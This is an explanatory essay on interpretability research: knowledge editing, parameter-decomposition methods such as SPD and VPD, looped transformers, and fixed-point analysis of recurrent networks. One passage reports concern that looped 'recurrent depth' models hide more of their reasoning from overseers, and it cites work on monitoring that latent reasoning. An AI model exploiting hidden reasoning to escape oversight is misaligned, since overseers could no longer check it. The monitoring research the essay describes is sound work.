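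The side effects of editing are probably the best evidence about what kind of address a fact has. According to *ALOE* (2026), current methods can disturb other facts about the same subject and often fail to change facts that follow from the edited one. For example, changing someone's birthplace might also change the model's answer about their employer, but not its answer about their country of birth. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites tests in which edits that worked on the original prompt became less reliable with natural questions, free-form answers or a series of edits.

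*ALOE* separates the problem of what to write from the problem of which activations should trigger it, which it calls the address problem. An address here is a region of activations, unlike the fixed list of positions in a Bloom filter. If the region is too narrow, the new fact appears only in response to the original wording, and if it is too broad, other answers change too. The address also selects a pattern of weights that other facts about the same subject depend on.

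## Groups of parameters as the unit of meaning

ROME edits a fact by making a pattern of changes across a whole matrix, and a linear associative memory also stores each pair as a pattern across its matrix. So perhaps meaning belongs to the pattern rather than to a single weight, which is only the sum of what many patterns contribute to one entry. Whoever stored the pairs in an associative memory knows the patterns, but researchers have to find them in a trained language model.

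### A matrix as a sum of patterns

The simplest pattern is a rank-one matrix, the outer product uvᵀ of two vectors. It takes the dot product of the input with v and multiplies u by the result. If u = (3, 1) and v = (1, 2), the matrix has the rows (3, 6) and (1, 2). For the input (1, 1), the dot product with v is 3, so the output is (9, 3). Every input gives a multiple of (3, 1). The four entries perform one operation together, and the 6 has no function apart from the other three.

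Every matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices, usually in infinitely many ways. The standard choice is singular value decomposition (SVD), in which the parts' input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are their output directions. The number of parts equals the rank of the matrix, which can't exceed its number of rows or columns.

This limit is a problem when features share dimensions. The matrix that stored features A, B and C in two dimensions has the columns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). SVD can split it into one part for the top row, (1, −0.5, −0.5), and another for the bottom row, (0, 0.87, −0.87). When only B or only C is active, the network needs both parts to store it. SVD has other solutions because the two parts are equally large, but none gives each of the three features its own part.

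Splitting the matrix into its three columns works better. When only B is active, the other two columns multiply zeros, so removing them changes nothing. SVD cannot produce this split because the split has three parts for a matrix of rank two, and those parts point in directions 120° apart.

### Conditions on the parts

Parameter decomposition removes SVD's limit on the number of parts. There are then far too many ways to split a matrix, so the parts have to meet other conditions. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, list four:

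1. The parts add up to the original weights.
2. On any one input, the network needs as few of the parts as possible.
3. The remaining parts can be removed in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output.
4. Each part is as simple as possible.

Without the demand for simplicity, the whole network could count as one part. The third condition, which allows removal in any combination, prevents a different problem. Someone could invent a separate part for every text in the training data, chosen so that this part alone reproduced the network's output on that text. The outputs would be perfect, but the parts would be a table of answers and would describe nothing inside the network. The third condition rules this out because leaving in parts made for other texts would disturb the output.

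Patterns that meet these conditions also remain valid under the changes of coordinates that make single weights arbitrary. Rotating the residual stream changes the entries of each part, but the parts still add up to the weight matrix in the new coordinates, and removing one has the same effect as before.

### Three versions of the method

Braun and colleagues introduced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) in January 2025. Each of its parts was a complete set of parameters, as large as the network itself. APD used gradients to estimate how much each part mattered for an input, then kept the k parts that mattered most. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) lists three problems with this method: it needed a lot of memory, it relied on gradient estimates, which are often poor, and the researcher had to choose k, even though nobody knows in advance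 how many parts an input needs in a real model.

Their replacement, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), came out in June 2025 and splits each matrix into rank-one parts called subcomponents. For a 768 by 3,072 matrix, each subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers to describe, compared with 2,359,296 for the full matrix. Researchers can group subcomponents that are always needed together into a larger parameter component, which may span several matrices.

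Instead of a fixed k, SPD has a causal-importance function. This is a set of small neural networks that use the model's activations to give each part a number g between 0 and 1 for each input. A g of 0 means that the part can be removed, and a g of 1 means that it has to stay. To test these predictions, SPD multiplies each part by a mask m, drawn at random between g and 1:

W′ = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

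Training adjusts the parts and the importance function together so that the network gives the same output with W′ as with the original weights. Setting every g to 1 would achieve this without finding anything out, so SPD adds a minimality loss:

minimality loss = average over inputs of (g₁ᵖ + g₂ᵖ + …), where p is a positive constant.

If every g is either 0 or 1, this is simply the average number of parts in use.

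Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tested SPD on toy networks, including one that stores five features in two dimensions. SPD could use up to 20 parts but used only five, each matching the column for one feature almost exactly. The other 15 shrank to nearly nothing. The researchers then inserted a 2 × 2 identity matrix, which passes a vector on unchanged, into the middle of the network. SPD split this matrix into two parts, but almost every input needs both, so they belong together as one component that carries all five features.

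A component is therefore an operation that need not correspond to a feature. The 2 × 2 matrix that connected A to P, B to Q and C to R had 1.5 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so it only makes every vector 1.5 times as long. Parameter decomposition would probably treat it as one operation instead of three connections.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended SPD to a toy transformer and to a single layer of GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues object that nobody had checked whether a model decomposed with SPD keeps its outputs under the worst possible choice of removals. Their method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), trains the parts so that the model keeps its outputs under such removals. The company Goodfire published the method online in May 2026.

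Random masks may not be enough. Suppose 100 parts all have a g of 0, although half of them add 3 to a word's score and the other half subtract 3. Removing all 100 leaves the score unchanged. With random masks, the contributions mostly cancel, and the score moves by about 7 on average. But keeping all the positive parts and removing all the negative ones raises it by 150. VPD looks for such combinations by gradient ascent, adjusting the masks step by step to make the output as wrong as possible. Training then has to raise the importance of the parts responsible or change the parts themselves.

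VPD also penalizes parts that the network needs often, because two unrelated operations can merge into one rank-one part. For example, uv₁ᵀ + uv₂ᵀ equals u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ, which is still rank-one. If each operation is needed on ten tokens, with no overlap, the minimality loss is the same whether they are merged or separate. The additional penalty multiplies each use by log₂(1 + n), where n is the number of uses in the batch of text. The penalty is about 88 for a merged part with 20 uses and about 69 in total for two parts with 10 uses each, so it favors keeping them separate.

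Anything in the original weights that the parts do not cover goes into a remainder. VPD keeps the remainder small and requires that it can always be removed.

### A language model in ten thousand parts

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters on the Pile, a large public collection of text. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million of the parameters, and left out the embeddings. VPD could use up to 38,912 parts but kept only 9,972 in use. An average token needs 205 of these, or 2.1 per cent. Each part takes at most 3,840 numbers to store, so the parts for an average token take fewer than 800,000 numbers, which is under 3 per cent of the count in the matrices.

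How well the parts reproduce the model depends on which ones are kept. The last column below gives the share of its training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss as the kept parts.

| What is kept | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Parts with random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
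| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Keeping only the parts that a token is supposed to need raises the loss by 0.23, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about a fifth. The original model had reached this loss after 12 per cent of its training, so the short description may miss much of what the model learned in the other 88 per cent. The only comparable figure Bushnaq and colleagues know of is 10 per cent, from a study that replaced a single layer of GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million features.

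The results are more worrying when an adversary chooses the removals. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the worst masks, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 40 after 320 steps, by which point the predictions bore no resemblance to the original ones. So the third condition holds only against a weak adversary. Bushnaq and colleagues expect better training to help, but they don't think complete robustness is desirable, because a strong enough adversary can add up random interference from unused parts. They suggest that a decomposition should withstand the removals researchers are likely to make in practice, but concede that they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough.

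When all four MLPs were replaced at once, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders did for the same number of active units, and also for the same number of active parameters. However, VPD had been trained to match the model's final output, and the transcoders to match each layer's output. When all the methods were trained on the same objective, VPD no longer had a clear lead, although its results depended less on which objective was used to evaluate it.

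In a test comparing how readable the units are, a language model saw several texts that activated a unit and one that didn't, and had to pick out the one that didn't. VPD's parts did about as well as ordinary transcoder features, as long as importances below 0.1 were ignored.

### Attention shared between heads

Transcoders replace MLPs, and researchers have had more trouble finding good units for attention. VPD can be applied to attention in the same way as to any other matrix. If the query and key matrices are both sums of rank-one parts, a head's combined matrix is a sum over pairs, one part from each:

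combined matrix = sum over all pairs of (u_Q · u_K) v_Q v_Kᵀ

Here v_Q is the direction that the query part reads from the current token, and v_K is the direction that the key part reads from an earlier one. The dot product u_Q · u_K is the pair's strength in that head. This strength also depends on the distance between the tokens, because this model uses rotary encoding. A part can span all the heads in a layer, so the same pair can have a different strength in each head.

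In the second layer, the network needs one particular query part on 96.7 per cent of tokens and one particular key part on 99.8 per cent. Together, these parts contribute most to the attention scores between nearby tokens, and they do so in several heads at once. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the pair's contribution from the attention scores, every head that had attended substantially to recent tokens stopped doing so. Interpretability researchers would normally call one of these heads the "previous token head", since about 60 per cent of its attention goes to the preceding token. The experiment suggests that the heads share this function.

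Another query part in the same layer responds to verbs such as "is", "was" and "seems". It pairs with one key part that responds to "it" and another that responds mainly to "there", which lets the model detect phrases such as "it is" and "there are". The query part also responds to the verb in "she is", but it is usually unnecessary there because neither key part is active. The query part's function therefore depends on the key parts it pairs with, even though it is made of thousands of weights.

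The pair for "it is" sometimes connects a verb to an "it" in an unrelated earlier sentence. This is an error if the pair stands for the phrase "it is", but correct if it stands for "there was an 'it' earlier". To tell which it stands for, we would need to know how later layers use the result, which Bushnaq and colleagues have not yet studied.

### Tracing and editing a prediction

For the text "The princess lost", the model gives the next word "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the parts that matter to this prediction and found 150 when an adversary could choose the masks for the others. The strongest influences on the prediction came by two routes:

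- Parts in the first layer's MLP respond to "princess", and attention in the fourth layer carries the information that she is female over to "lost". Removing a single part of that attention layer changes the model's top prediction to "his".
- Parts in the third layer's MLP respond to "lost" and make it more likely that a pronoun comes next.

When the team searched without an adversary, they found only six parts, nearly all from these two routes. The six give "her" a probability of 0.895 when run on their own, higher than in the intact model. But the probability falls below 0.0005 with the worst choice of masks for the other parts. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that six parts are enough to produce the answer but are far from a full account of how the model does so, since they don't suppress the routes that lead to other words. Drori's pruned circuits had a similar fault. Even the set of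 150 is incomplete, because an adversary can still lower the probability to 0.443.

Not all the parts are easy to interpret either. One on the first route responds to female names and text about women, but also to other contexts, many of them scientific, so it is polysemantic, as a neuron can be.

If a part performs one operation, changing the part should change that operation and little else. To test this, the team chose a part in the third layer's MLP that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They kept the direction it reads but made it write strongly in the direction of the token "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. Like a ROME edit, this change adds a rank-one matrix to the weights. But ROME gets its reading direction from a prompt about the fact to be changed, while this edit took its direction from a decomposition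 made before any edit was planned.

For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters to make the same change. An adapter trained on 947 examples did better than the manual edit, with fewer side effects both near the emoticons and in other text. One trained on only 10 examples had fewer side effects near the emoticons but more elsewhere. The team says it cherry-picked the example because the model had several parts that dealt only with emoticons. The edit is good evidence that this part has a specific causal role, but weak evidence about the other 9,971 parts.

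### Sparse patterns instead of sparse use

VPD's parts are sparse in that each token needs few of them, but a part can involve every entry of its matrix. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Sparse Weight Decomposition (SWD), which makes the parts themselves sparse. SWD approximates a matrix W by a product AB, in which most entries of A and B are zero. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a rank-one part that reads from a few coordinates and writes to a few. SWD doesn't use an importance function to determine when a part is in use. It only has to match the original matrix's output on a small sample of text, and one variant uses no text at all.

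For one MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, SWD came close to the original model's loss after a few thousand tokens of text, while the methods it was compared with needed about a million. Yan and colleagues also replaced all 48 of the model's attention and MLP matrices at once, keeping 26.8 million non-zero numbers. Together, the small errors in each matrix raised the loss to 3.90, and retraining the non-zero numbers lowered it to 3.44. A model trained to be sparse from the start, with the same number of non-zero weights, had a loss of 3.45 but needed about 140 times as much text.

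To find the circuit for a task, Yan and colleagues rank the parts by their estimated effect and keep the top ones. In their single-matrix tests, SWD needed fewer non-zero weights than transcoders or a modified version of VPD to preserve the model's performance on tasks such as choosing the right pronoun. They had to modify VPD because the original didn't reproduce the matrix well enough. Counting non-zero weights also favours SWD, which is designed to have few of them. The comparison with SVD is more informative, since SVD reproduces the matrix exactly but needed more non-zero weights for the same tasks. This suggests that SWD needs fewer weights because of its sparsity and not merely because it splits the matrix into parts.

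Sparsity makes SWD's parts depend on the coordinates in which the model happens to be stored, a drawback that VPD's parts avoid. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the parts are not unique and can change with the sample of text, the starting point and the number of non-zero weights allowed. They recommend treating the circuits as explanations of particular tasks, not as the mechanisms of the network.

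### Whether the parts are really there

VPD is more ambitious and aims to find the mechanisms that the network itself uses. Bushnaq and colleagues describe parts that meet all four conditions as strong candidates for a network's "ground truth" mechanisms, but add in a footnote that one would first have to accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. They assume that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms equally on every input. If that is false, the network has no separable parts for any decomposition to find.

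The paper's best evidence that VPD finds something real is that the number of parts in use hardly changed when VPD was run with half, the same, twice and four times as many possible parts. Transcoders given more features used more of them, splitting broad features into narrow ones. If VPD only filled the available space, it should also have used more parts. However, a stable number could also mean that the training objective favours one solution, whether or not the network is organized that way.

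The training objective clearly influences the result. VPD's training rewards using few parts per token, so the figure of 205 partly reflects that pressure. Two versions of the method also gave different results for the same kind of network, a toy model that computes functions of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons. APD split the matrix leading out of the neurons into about 100 components, roughly one for each input. SPD found a single component made of 50 parts that are always needed together. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey attribute APD's result to a poor choice of k, and point out that SPD reproduces the network's computations more closely. But they had been unsure beforehand which answer was right, and SPD also gave roughly one part per input when they set its minimality penalty too high. The higher error in that case showed that something was wrong, but such a mistake would be harder to detect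 in a language model, where every decomposition so far has some error.

The main reply to this objection is that parameter decomposition has less freedom to invent structure than a transcoder does. A transcoder can compute things that the MLP it replaces can't, whereas every combination of VPD's parts is a possible setting of the original network's weights. This is an advantage, but many different sets of parts can add up to the same weights, so choosing among them still depends on what counts as simple. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no general measure of simplicity and no reason to think their current one is the best. They add that a short list of the parts in use is not yet a short account of the computation, because it leaves out how the parts interact in the nonlinear steps.

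Scale is the most practical objection. Kimi K3 has about 42,000 times as many parameters as the model that Goodfire decomposed. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applied VPD to one matrix in each of three larger models. To test whether the resulting parts were coherent, it asked a language model judge to pick the intruder from five texts, where guessing is right 20 per cent of the time. The judge was right 37 per cent of the time for GPT-2 small, but did no better than chance for Gemma-2-2B (20 per cent) and Qwen-3-8B (22 per cent). The test comes from the developers of a competing method, and VPD might do better if its own developers tuned it or if it covered the whole model. Still, the test is a reason to doubt that the results from four layers will carry over to larger models without further work.

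Cao and colleagues think the difficulty is that weights alone don't determine which parts a model uses. Their method, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), learns activation features together with the parts and links each part to one feature. It also trains each part on the output of its own matrix instead of the whole model's output. With ASPD, the judge was right 68, 62 and 57 per cent of the time for the same three matrices. But unlike VPD, ASPD doesn't require its parts to add up to the original weights, or its unused parts to be removable in any combination. By Cao and colleagues' definition, a transcoder is also a kind of parameter decomposition, so some of the gain in readability may come from returning to activation features.

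Cao and colleagues also applied ASPD to the whole of GPT-2 small, splitting its 72 matrices into 442,368 parts. (Yan and colleagues count 48 matrices because the model stores each layer's query, key and value weights in one matrix.) They tested the parts on a task that researchers had already traced to particular attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary", and some heads help by steering later heads away from the repeated name. Cao and colleagues found parts in those heads that respond to names, and removing one query part and one key part from a single head greatly weakened its attention to the repeated name. Other parts were less specific than the mechanism they belonged to. One responded to any token that follows a name, although the task requires the model to recognize what followed "John".

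## Recurrent and cyclic networks

The results of ablating a weight or tracing its virtual connections are easiest to interpret when a signal passes through the weight only once. In a network with a cycle, a signal can return to the same weight, so the weight's input can depend on its earlier output.

One pass of an ordinary transformer contains no cycle. Each layer takes its input from the layers before it, and attention only brings in information from the same token or earlier ones. We could therefore number the activations so that each depends only on lower-numbered ones. But people also describe language models as recurrent, looped or full of feedback, and these words can refer to four different arrangements.

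### Four kinds of repetition

- **Recurrence over time.** A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a state from each step to the next. A common form is h_t = f(W h_(t−1) + U x_t), where x_t is the new item, h_(t−1) is the previous state, and the matrices W and U are the same at every step.
- **Looping over depth.** A looped transformer passes each token through the same layers several times before it predicts the next token. The state that returns to the first layer is a full vector for every token.
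- **A model reading its own output.** When an ordinary language model takes in the tokens it has already chosen, the cycle goes through the text, outside the network. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to jotting down the working for a hard maths problem, since a model can do only so much in one pass.
- **Feedback in a brain.** Neurons connect in cycles and act at the same time, so there is no fixed order in which each neuron does its part once.

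How much information returns differs greatly between these cases. In the small transformer with 4,096 tokens, a chosen token carries at most 12 bits, while the residual stream of one token holds 256 numbers. (The model also keeps keys and values from earlier tokens, but it could recompute these from the text.)

Some designs combine the first two arrangements. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) reports tests at Meta of one such design, the Parallel Loop Transformer. In it, each loop after the first receives the current token's embedding plus the state that the previous loop computed for the preceding token.

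### What a weight does inside a loop

The simplest cycle is one unit that feeds itself. Suppose its value is x, its outside input is u, and its feedback weight is w, with no nonlinear function. At each step, the new x is wx + u. If u stays at 1 and w is 0.5, x goes through 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 and settles at 2. In general, x settles where x = wx + u, so

x = u / (1 − w).

The factor 1/(1 − w) is the gain, the amount by which the loop multiplies a steady input.

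| Feedback weight w | Gain | Gain if w is 0.005 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.02 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10.5 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 200 |

The same small change to the weight w adds 1 per cent to the gain in the first row and doubles it in the last. If w is 1, the unit adds up its inputs and never settles. If w is above 1, its value grows without limit. Rounding a weight from 0.99 to 1.00 would barely affect most feedforward networks, but it leaves this unit without a resting state.

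Now suppose the first unit feeds a second with weight a, and the second feeds back to the first with weight b. Each trip around the loop multiplies a signal by ab. Adding the original signal and all its returns gives the first unit a gain of 1 + ab + (ab)² + …, which equals 1/(1 − ab) provided ab is between −1 and 1.

The effect of each weight on that gain depends on the other weight. The gain is 10 when a is 0.9 and b is 1, and also when a is 9 and b is 0.1. Raising b by 0.01 increases the gain to 11 in the first case and to 100 in the second. Multiplying one weight by a factor and dividing the other by it is a symmetry, like rescaling a neuron, as long as nothing else takes input from the second unit. Ablation doesn't separate the weights' contributions either. Setting either weight to zero lowers the gain from 10 to 1, so each appears to be responsible for 90 per cent of the output.

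With many units, the formula becomes x = (I − W)⁻¹u, where W is the matrix of all the connections and I is the identity matrix. An entry of W gives the direct effect of one unit on another. The corresponding entry of the inverse gives the total effect, which can depend on every weight in every cycle the two units belong to. The network settles if the spectral radius of W, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is below 1. This condition generalizes the ones on w and ab in the small examples, since the spectral radius of the two-unit loop is the square root of |ab|.

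### Unrolling a loop

Unrolling removes a cycle by drawing a separate copy of the network for each step, with each copy feeding the next. The result is an ordinary feedforward network, except that all the copies have the same weights. Researchers can then use methods designed for feedforward networks, including backpropagation to train the weights.

A loop that runs a fixed number of times can be unrolled exactly, with one copy of its units for each pass. Exactly unrolling a loop that runs until it settles would take infinitely many copies, although a few may be close enough. For the unit with w = 0.5, ten copies give a gain of 1.998 instead of 2. With w = 0.99, ten copies give a gain of only 9.6 instead of 100, and it takes 459 copies to get within 1 per cent.

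The drawback of unrolling is that each parameter has a role at every step. Suppose the unit starts at 1, receives no further input and runs for three steps with w = 0.9. Its final value is 0.9³ = 0.729. Backpropagation computes the slope of this value with respect to the weight in each copy, which is 0.81, and adds the three slopes to get 2.43 because the copies share one parameter. In a larger network, the slopes can have opposite signs. If raising the weight at step 1 would reduce the loss as fast as lowering it at step 2, the two slopes cancel and the weight doesn't change. Its value is then a compromise between the two steps and may not be ideal for either.

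Researchers can also ablate a weight in an unrolled network by setting it to zero in every copy, which tests the parameter, or in only one copy, which tests what the weight does at that step. The second test is more specific, but no setting of the original network's parameters would have the same effect.

### Looped transformers

Nanbeige4.2-3B, a language model from July 2026, passes each token twice through its stack of 22 transformer blocks (each one attention layer and one MLP), for 44 block applications. Its developers found that more than two passes brought little further improvement and made training slower and less stable (Nanbeige LLM Lab, *Nanbeige4.2-3B*, 2026). ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs 48 blocks four times, for 192 applications. Both models unroll exactly into deep feedforward networks with repeated weights.

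The extra passes do not seem to let a model store more knowledge. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu et al., 2025) attributes the advantage of Ouro, the looped model it introduced, to better use of knowledge rather than greater capacity to store it, as one would expect if the parameters set the limit on storage. Looping adds more steps of computation. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi et al., 2025) argues that a looped model can simulate a chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes before its answer, without writing it down.

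This is why a report about GPT-6 Astra caused alarm in September 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* described a technique called recurrent depth that improved the model but would also make less of its reasoning visible. OpenAI had not confirmed the use of looping when Astra came out. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of computation in the company's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That would fit either a model that runs its layers twice or one that has more layers. Astra's weights aren't public, so outsiders can't check.

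### Whether a weight does the same job on every pass

A weight of 0.04 performs the same operation on every pass, multiplying its input by 0.04. It is harder to tell whether the weight serves the same purpose in each layer it belongs to.

Several studies suggest that a layer reused across loops mostly does the same job each time. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) compared attention patterns across eight loops of four models. A layer's pattern on one loop most resembled its own pattern on other loops. Each loop also went through much the same stages as a complete standard transformer, with the later layers refining the prediction of the next token. *From Growing to Looping* (Kapl and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that in models that repeat a four-layer block, the size of attention's contribution followed a four-layer cycle.

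Ouro's early layers are an exception, because they do something on later loops that they don't do on the first. Ouro has no separate final layers, so every loop ends with a state that is ready for predicting a token. Blayney and colleagues found that the early layers of later loops convert that state back into a form less suited to prediction, whereas on the first loop there is nothing to convert back.

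Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, tested whether individual attention heads change roles between loops. They described each head in the last looped layer by eight statistics about where it attends, and measured how much these changed from loop to loop, relative to the differences between heads. A score of 0 means a head's role is fixed, and a score of 1 means nothing consistent distinguishes it from other heads. Eight looped language models scored between 0.02 and 0.44, and about half of the change was common to all the heads. Earlier work on looped vision transformers, by contrast, had found heads that do change roles. The test covers only where a head attends, so it would miss a head that attends to the same word on two loops but copies different information from it.

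Similar evidence comes from probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from a network's activations. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, trained probes to pick the best of several candidate answers from Ouro's activations. At layer 8, they were right 40 per cent of the time on the first loop (chance was 28 per cent), 56 per cent on the second and 63 per cent on the third. The signal on the first loop is probably weaker but in much the same direction, since a probe trained on the fourth loop read the first almost as well as a probe trained on the first.

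### One set of weights, several operations

The strongest evidence that the same weights can perform different computations comes from puzzles with known intermediate steps. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) gave small looped models a list of arrows between nodes, a starting node and the instruction to follow the arrows for eight steps. Training rewarded only the final answer. The model's prediction, read out after every loop, advanced mainly by one node per loop in some cases and mainly by two in others, even within the same model.

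They then froze one model's weights and inserted a trained linear map just before an extra loop. The map changed each token's vector separately, so the map alone couldn't follow an arrow. With one map, the loop moved one step ahead in 99.6 per cent of cases, compared with 48.2 per cent without a map. With another, it moved two steps ahead in 98.2 per cent of cases.

Much of the switch went through attention. Wu and colleagues lightly fine-tuned Ouro-2.6B on a language puzzle about who ends up holding a letter after several transfers, and again trained a map to steer it. They then copied only the attention patterns of 16 heads from a steered run into an unsteered one. This raised the unsteered run's correct answers from 0 to 248 out of 256.

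A trained map could create an operation that the model never uses on its own. This is less likely because the unsteered models already moved at both speeds, and because training the underlying models differently changed which steps the maps could produce. The weights seem to make several operations available, with the incoming state helping to select one. So even a complete description of what a weight contributes on one loop might not hold on the next.

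How much a model does in each loop also depends on how many loops it has. Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (*Inside the Loop*, 2026) used a similar puzzle with 16 nodes in a ring and tested where in the network each intermediate node became readable. In a model that ran four layers eight times, the nodes appeared one after another, a few layers apart. An ordinary 32-layer model with eight times as many parameters failed in all five training runs with the same settings. It succeeded in four out of five at a lower learning rate, but in the four-step example, all the intermediate nodes first became readable between layers 26 and 30. The looped model's computation is easier to follow, despite its shared weights.

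To test whether sharing weights is a compromise, Ekbote and colleagues gave each loop its own small correction to the shared weights, in the form of a LoRA adapter. The corrections hardly helped models with two loops but clearly helped those with four or eight, which suggests that later loops would work better with slightly different weights. However, a model with eight loops also gets four times as many extra parameters as one with two, which may explain part of the larger benefit. In the 300-million-parameter models, the corrections added only 1.1 to 4.3 per cent to the parameters outside the embeddings.

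These studies all examine layers, heads or directions. A single weight could still change roles from one loop to the next, even if the head it belongs to keeps the same role.

### When a looped model settles

The gain formula also helps explain which looped models stay stable. Blayney and colleagues write the update from one loop to the next as

x_(t+1) = A x_t + B e + R,

where x is the state, e is the embedded input, and R stands for everything nonlinear, including attention and the MLPs. In a plain loop, the residual stream passes through unchanged and the layers add to it, so A is the identity matrix. This is the unit with a feedback weight of exactly 1, which never settles. Some models instead feed the input in again on every loop and mix it with the state through a learned matrix, which can bring the spectral radius of A below 1. In three ordinary models that researchers had converted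 to loops in this way, it was between 0.45 and 0.52.

Blayney and colleagues tested the effect of A on its own by replacing it with a single number in small models trained with at most 16 loops. When the number was 0.25, the model's perplexity and its stages stayed steady for up to 128 loops. Setting it to 1.0 made the state keep growing, and predictions got worse when the model ran for more loops than it had in training. It is unusual for a single parameter to have such a clear, testable role, though the researchers designed this one to have it.

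The layers can still compute different things when the network settles at a fixed point (a state that the update leaves unchanged). If the state at the end of the block stops changing from loop to loop, so does the state after each layer inside it, but these states can differ from one another, and the network then repeats the same cycle of states. The 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro, which doesn't feed its input in again, kept drifting instead. Olszowiec and colleagues used a looser test, which counted a token as settled if the last steps of six loops were less than a quarter the size of the first. They found that 10 to 19 per cent of tokens settled in that model and 93 to 96 per cent in the larger Ouro.

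A loop that settles also loses the effect of its starting value. With a feedback weight of 0.5, an error in the starting value halves on every step and falls below a thousandth of its original size after ten steps. Olszowiec and colleagues added noise to the starting state of looped models at the last token of the prompt. Models that receive the prompt again on every loop kept working with noise 50 times as large as the state. Models that receive it only once, including Ouro, store the prompt only in the starting state, and they produced broken or unrelated text when the noise was four times as large as the state.

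### Fixed points as a way of reading a network

Researchers have used fixed points to understand recurrent networks since before transformers existed. A single unit that replaces its state x with tanh(2x) at each step has three fixed points, at 0, about 0.96 and about −0.96. Near 0, a small deviation doubles at every step, so the state moves away from 0. Near 0.96, a deviation shrinks to about a sixth of its size at every step, so the state returns to 0.96. An input pulse of −2 pushes the unit from the positive state to the negative one, where it stays after the pulse ends. The unit therefore stores one bit, the direction of the last strong pulse. With a weight of 0.9 instead of 2, the only fixed point is 0, so the state decays to 0 after a pulse and the bit is lost.

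The weight of 2 makes the memory possible, but the bit itself is in the activation.

Sussillo and Barak (2013), in *Opening the Black Box*, applied this analysis to trained networks with many units. Their method has three steps:

1. Define the speed of the network at a state as the size of the change that the next update would make.
2. Starting from states the network visits, search by gradient descent for places where the speed is zero or nearly zero.
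3. Around each such place, replace the network with its linear approximation, and use the eigenvalues to find the directions in which small deviations grow or shrink.

One of their networks had to store the sign of the latest pulse on each of three inputs. They found eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of signs. Saddle points lay between the stable points and guided the network from one stored combination to another. A saddle point attracts the state from most directions and repels it along a few.

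This explains how the network does its task and predicts what a pulse will do in each state. But it describes states and directions of activity, and doesn't give a meaning to any one weight, because the linear approximation around a fixed point combines all the recurrent weights with the slopes of the units' activation functions at that state. It also works best when the network has a few states where its activity slows down.

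### Wiring and function in brains

Neuroscientists face a similar problem with less information. A connectome maps the connections between neurons, but it usually leaves out much about how strongly each neuron responds to its input. This matters a great deal in a loop. Suppose a wiring diagram puts the product of the weights around a loop at 0.9. The gain would be 10, but if one neuron responds 10 per cent more strongly than assumed, the gain would be 100. In a chain without a loop, the same error would change the output by only 10 per cent.

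Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated more than 20 million versions of a circuit of three model neurons, varying the neurons' properties and the strengths of their connections. The circuit was based on one that drives rhythmic stomach movements in crustaceans. About 450,000 versions produced a realistic rhythm. A connection could be strong in one of these and weak in another that behaved almost identically, because other properties compensated.

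Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, tested whether knowing the exact connection strengths is enough to predict a network's activity. They trained a "student" network to reproduce the activity of a "teacher" with the same weights but unknown single-neuron properties. The shared weights often did not determine the activity. Recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons were enough to remove the ambiguity, so that the student also predicted the activity of the unrecorded neurons.

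Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) present evidence on the other side in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*. They modeled the motion-detecting part of a fruit fly's visual system. They fixed the connections between 64 cell types according to the connectome and trained the remaining 734 parameters so that the network could detect motion in video. They used no recordings of the fly's neurons in training, but the model's predictions agreed with measurements from 26 studies.

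The fly result contradicts the others less directly than it may seem to, because the team knew what the circuit was for and used that task to choose the missing values. They also found that the approach works better when each neuron has few connections, as in real brains. So wiring can reveal a lot about function when other information, such as a known task or a few recordings, narrows down the possibilities, but much less on its own.

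### Recurrent networks with every weight known

An artificial network has none of this uncertainty, since its file contains every parameter and researchers can record any activation. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque et al., 2025) is one of the most detailed studies of a trained recurrent network. It examines a network with about 1.3 million parameters that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The network can solve more levels if it runs for extra steps before moving.

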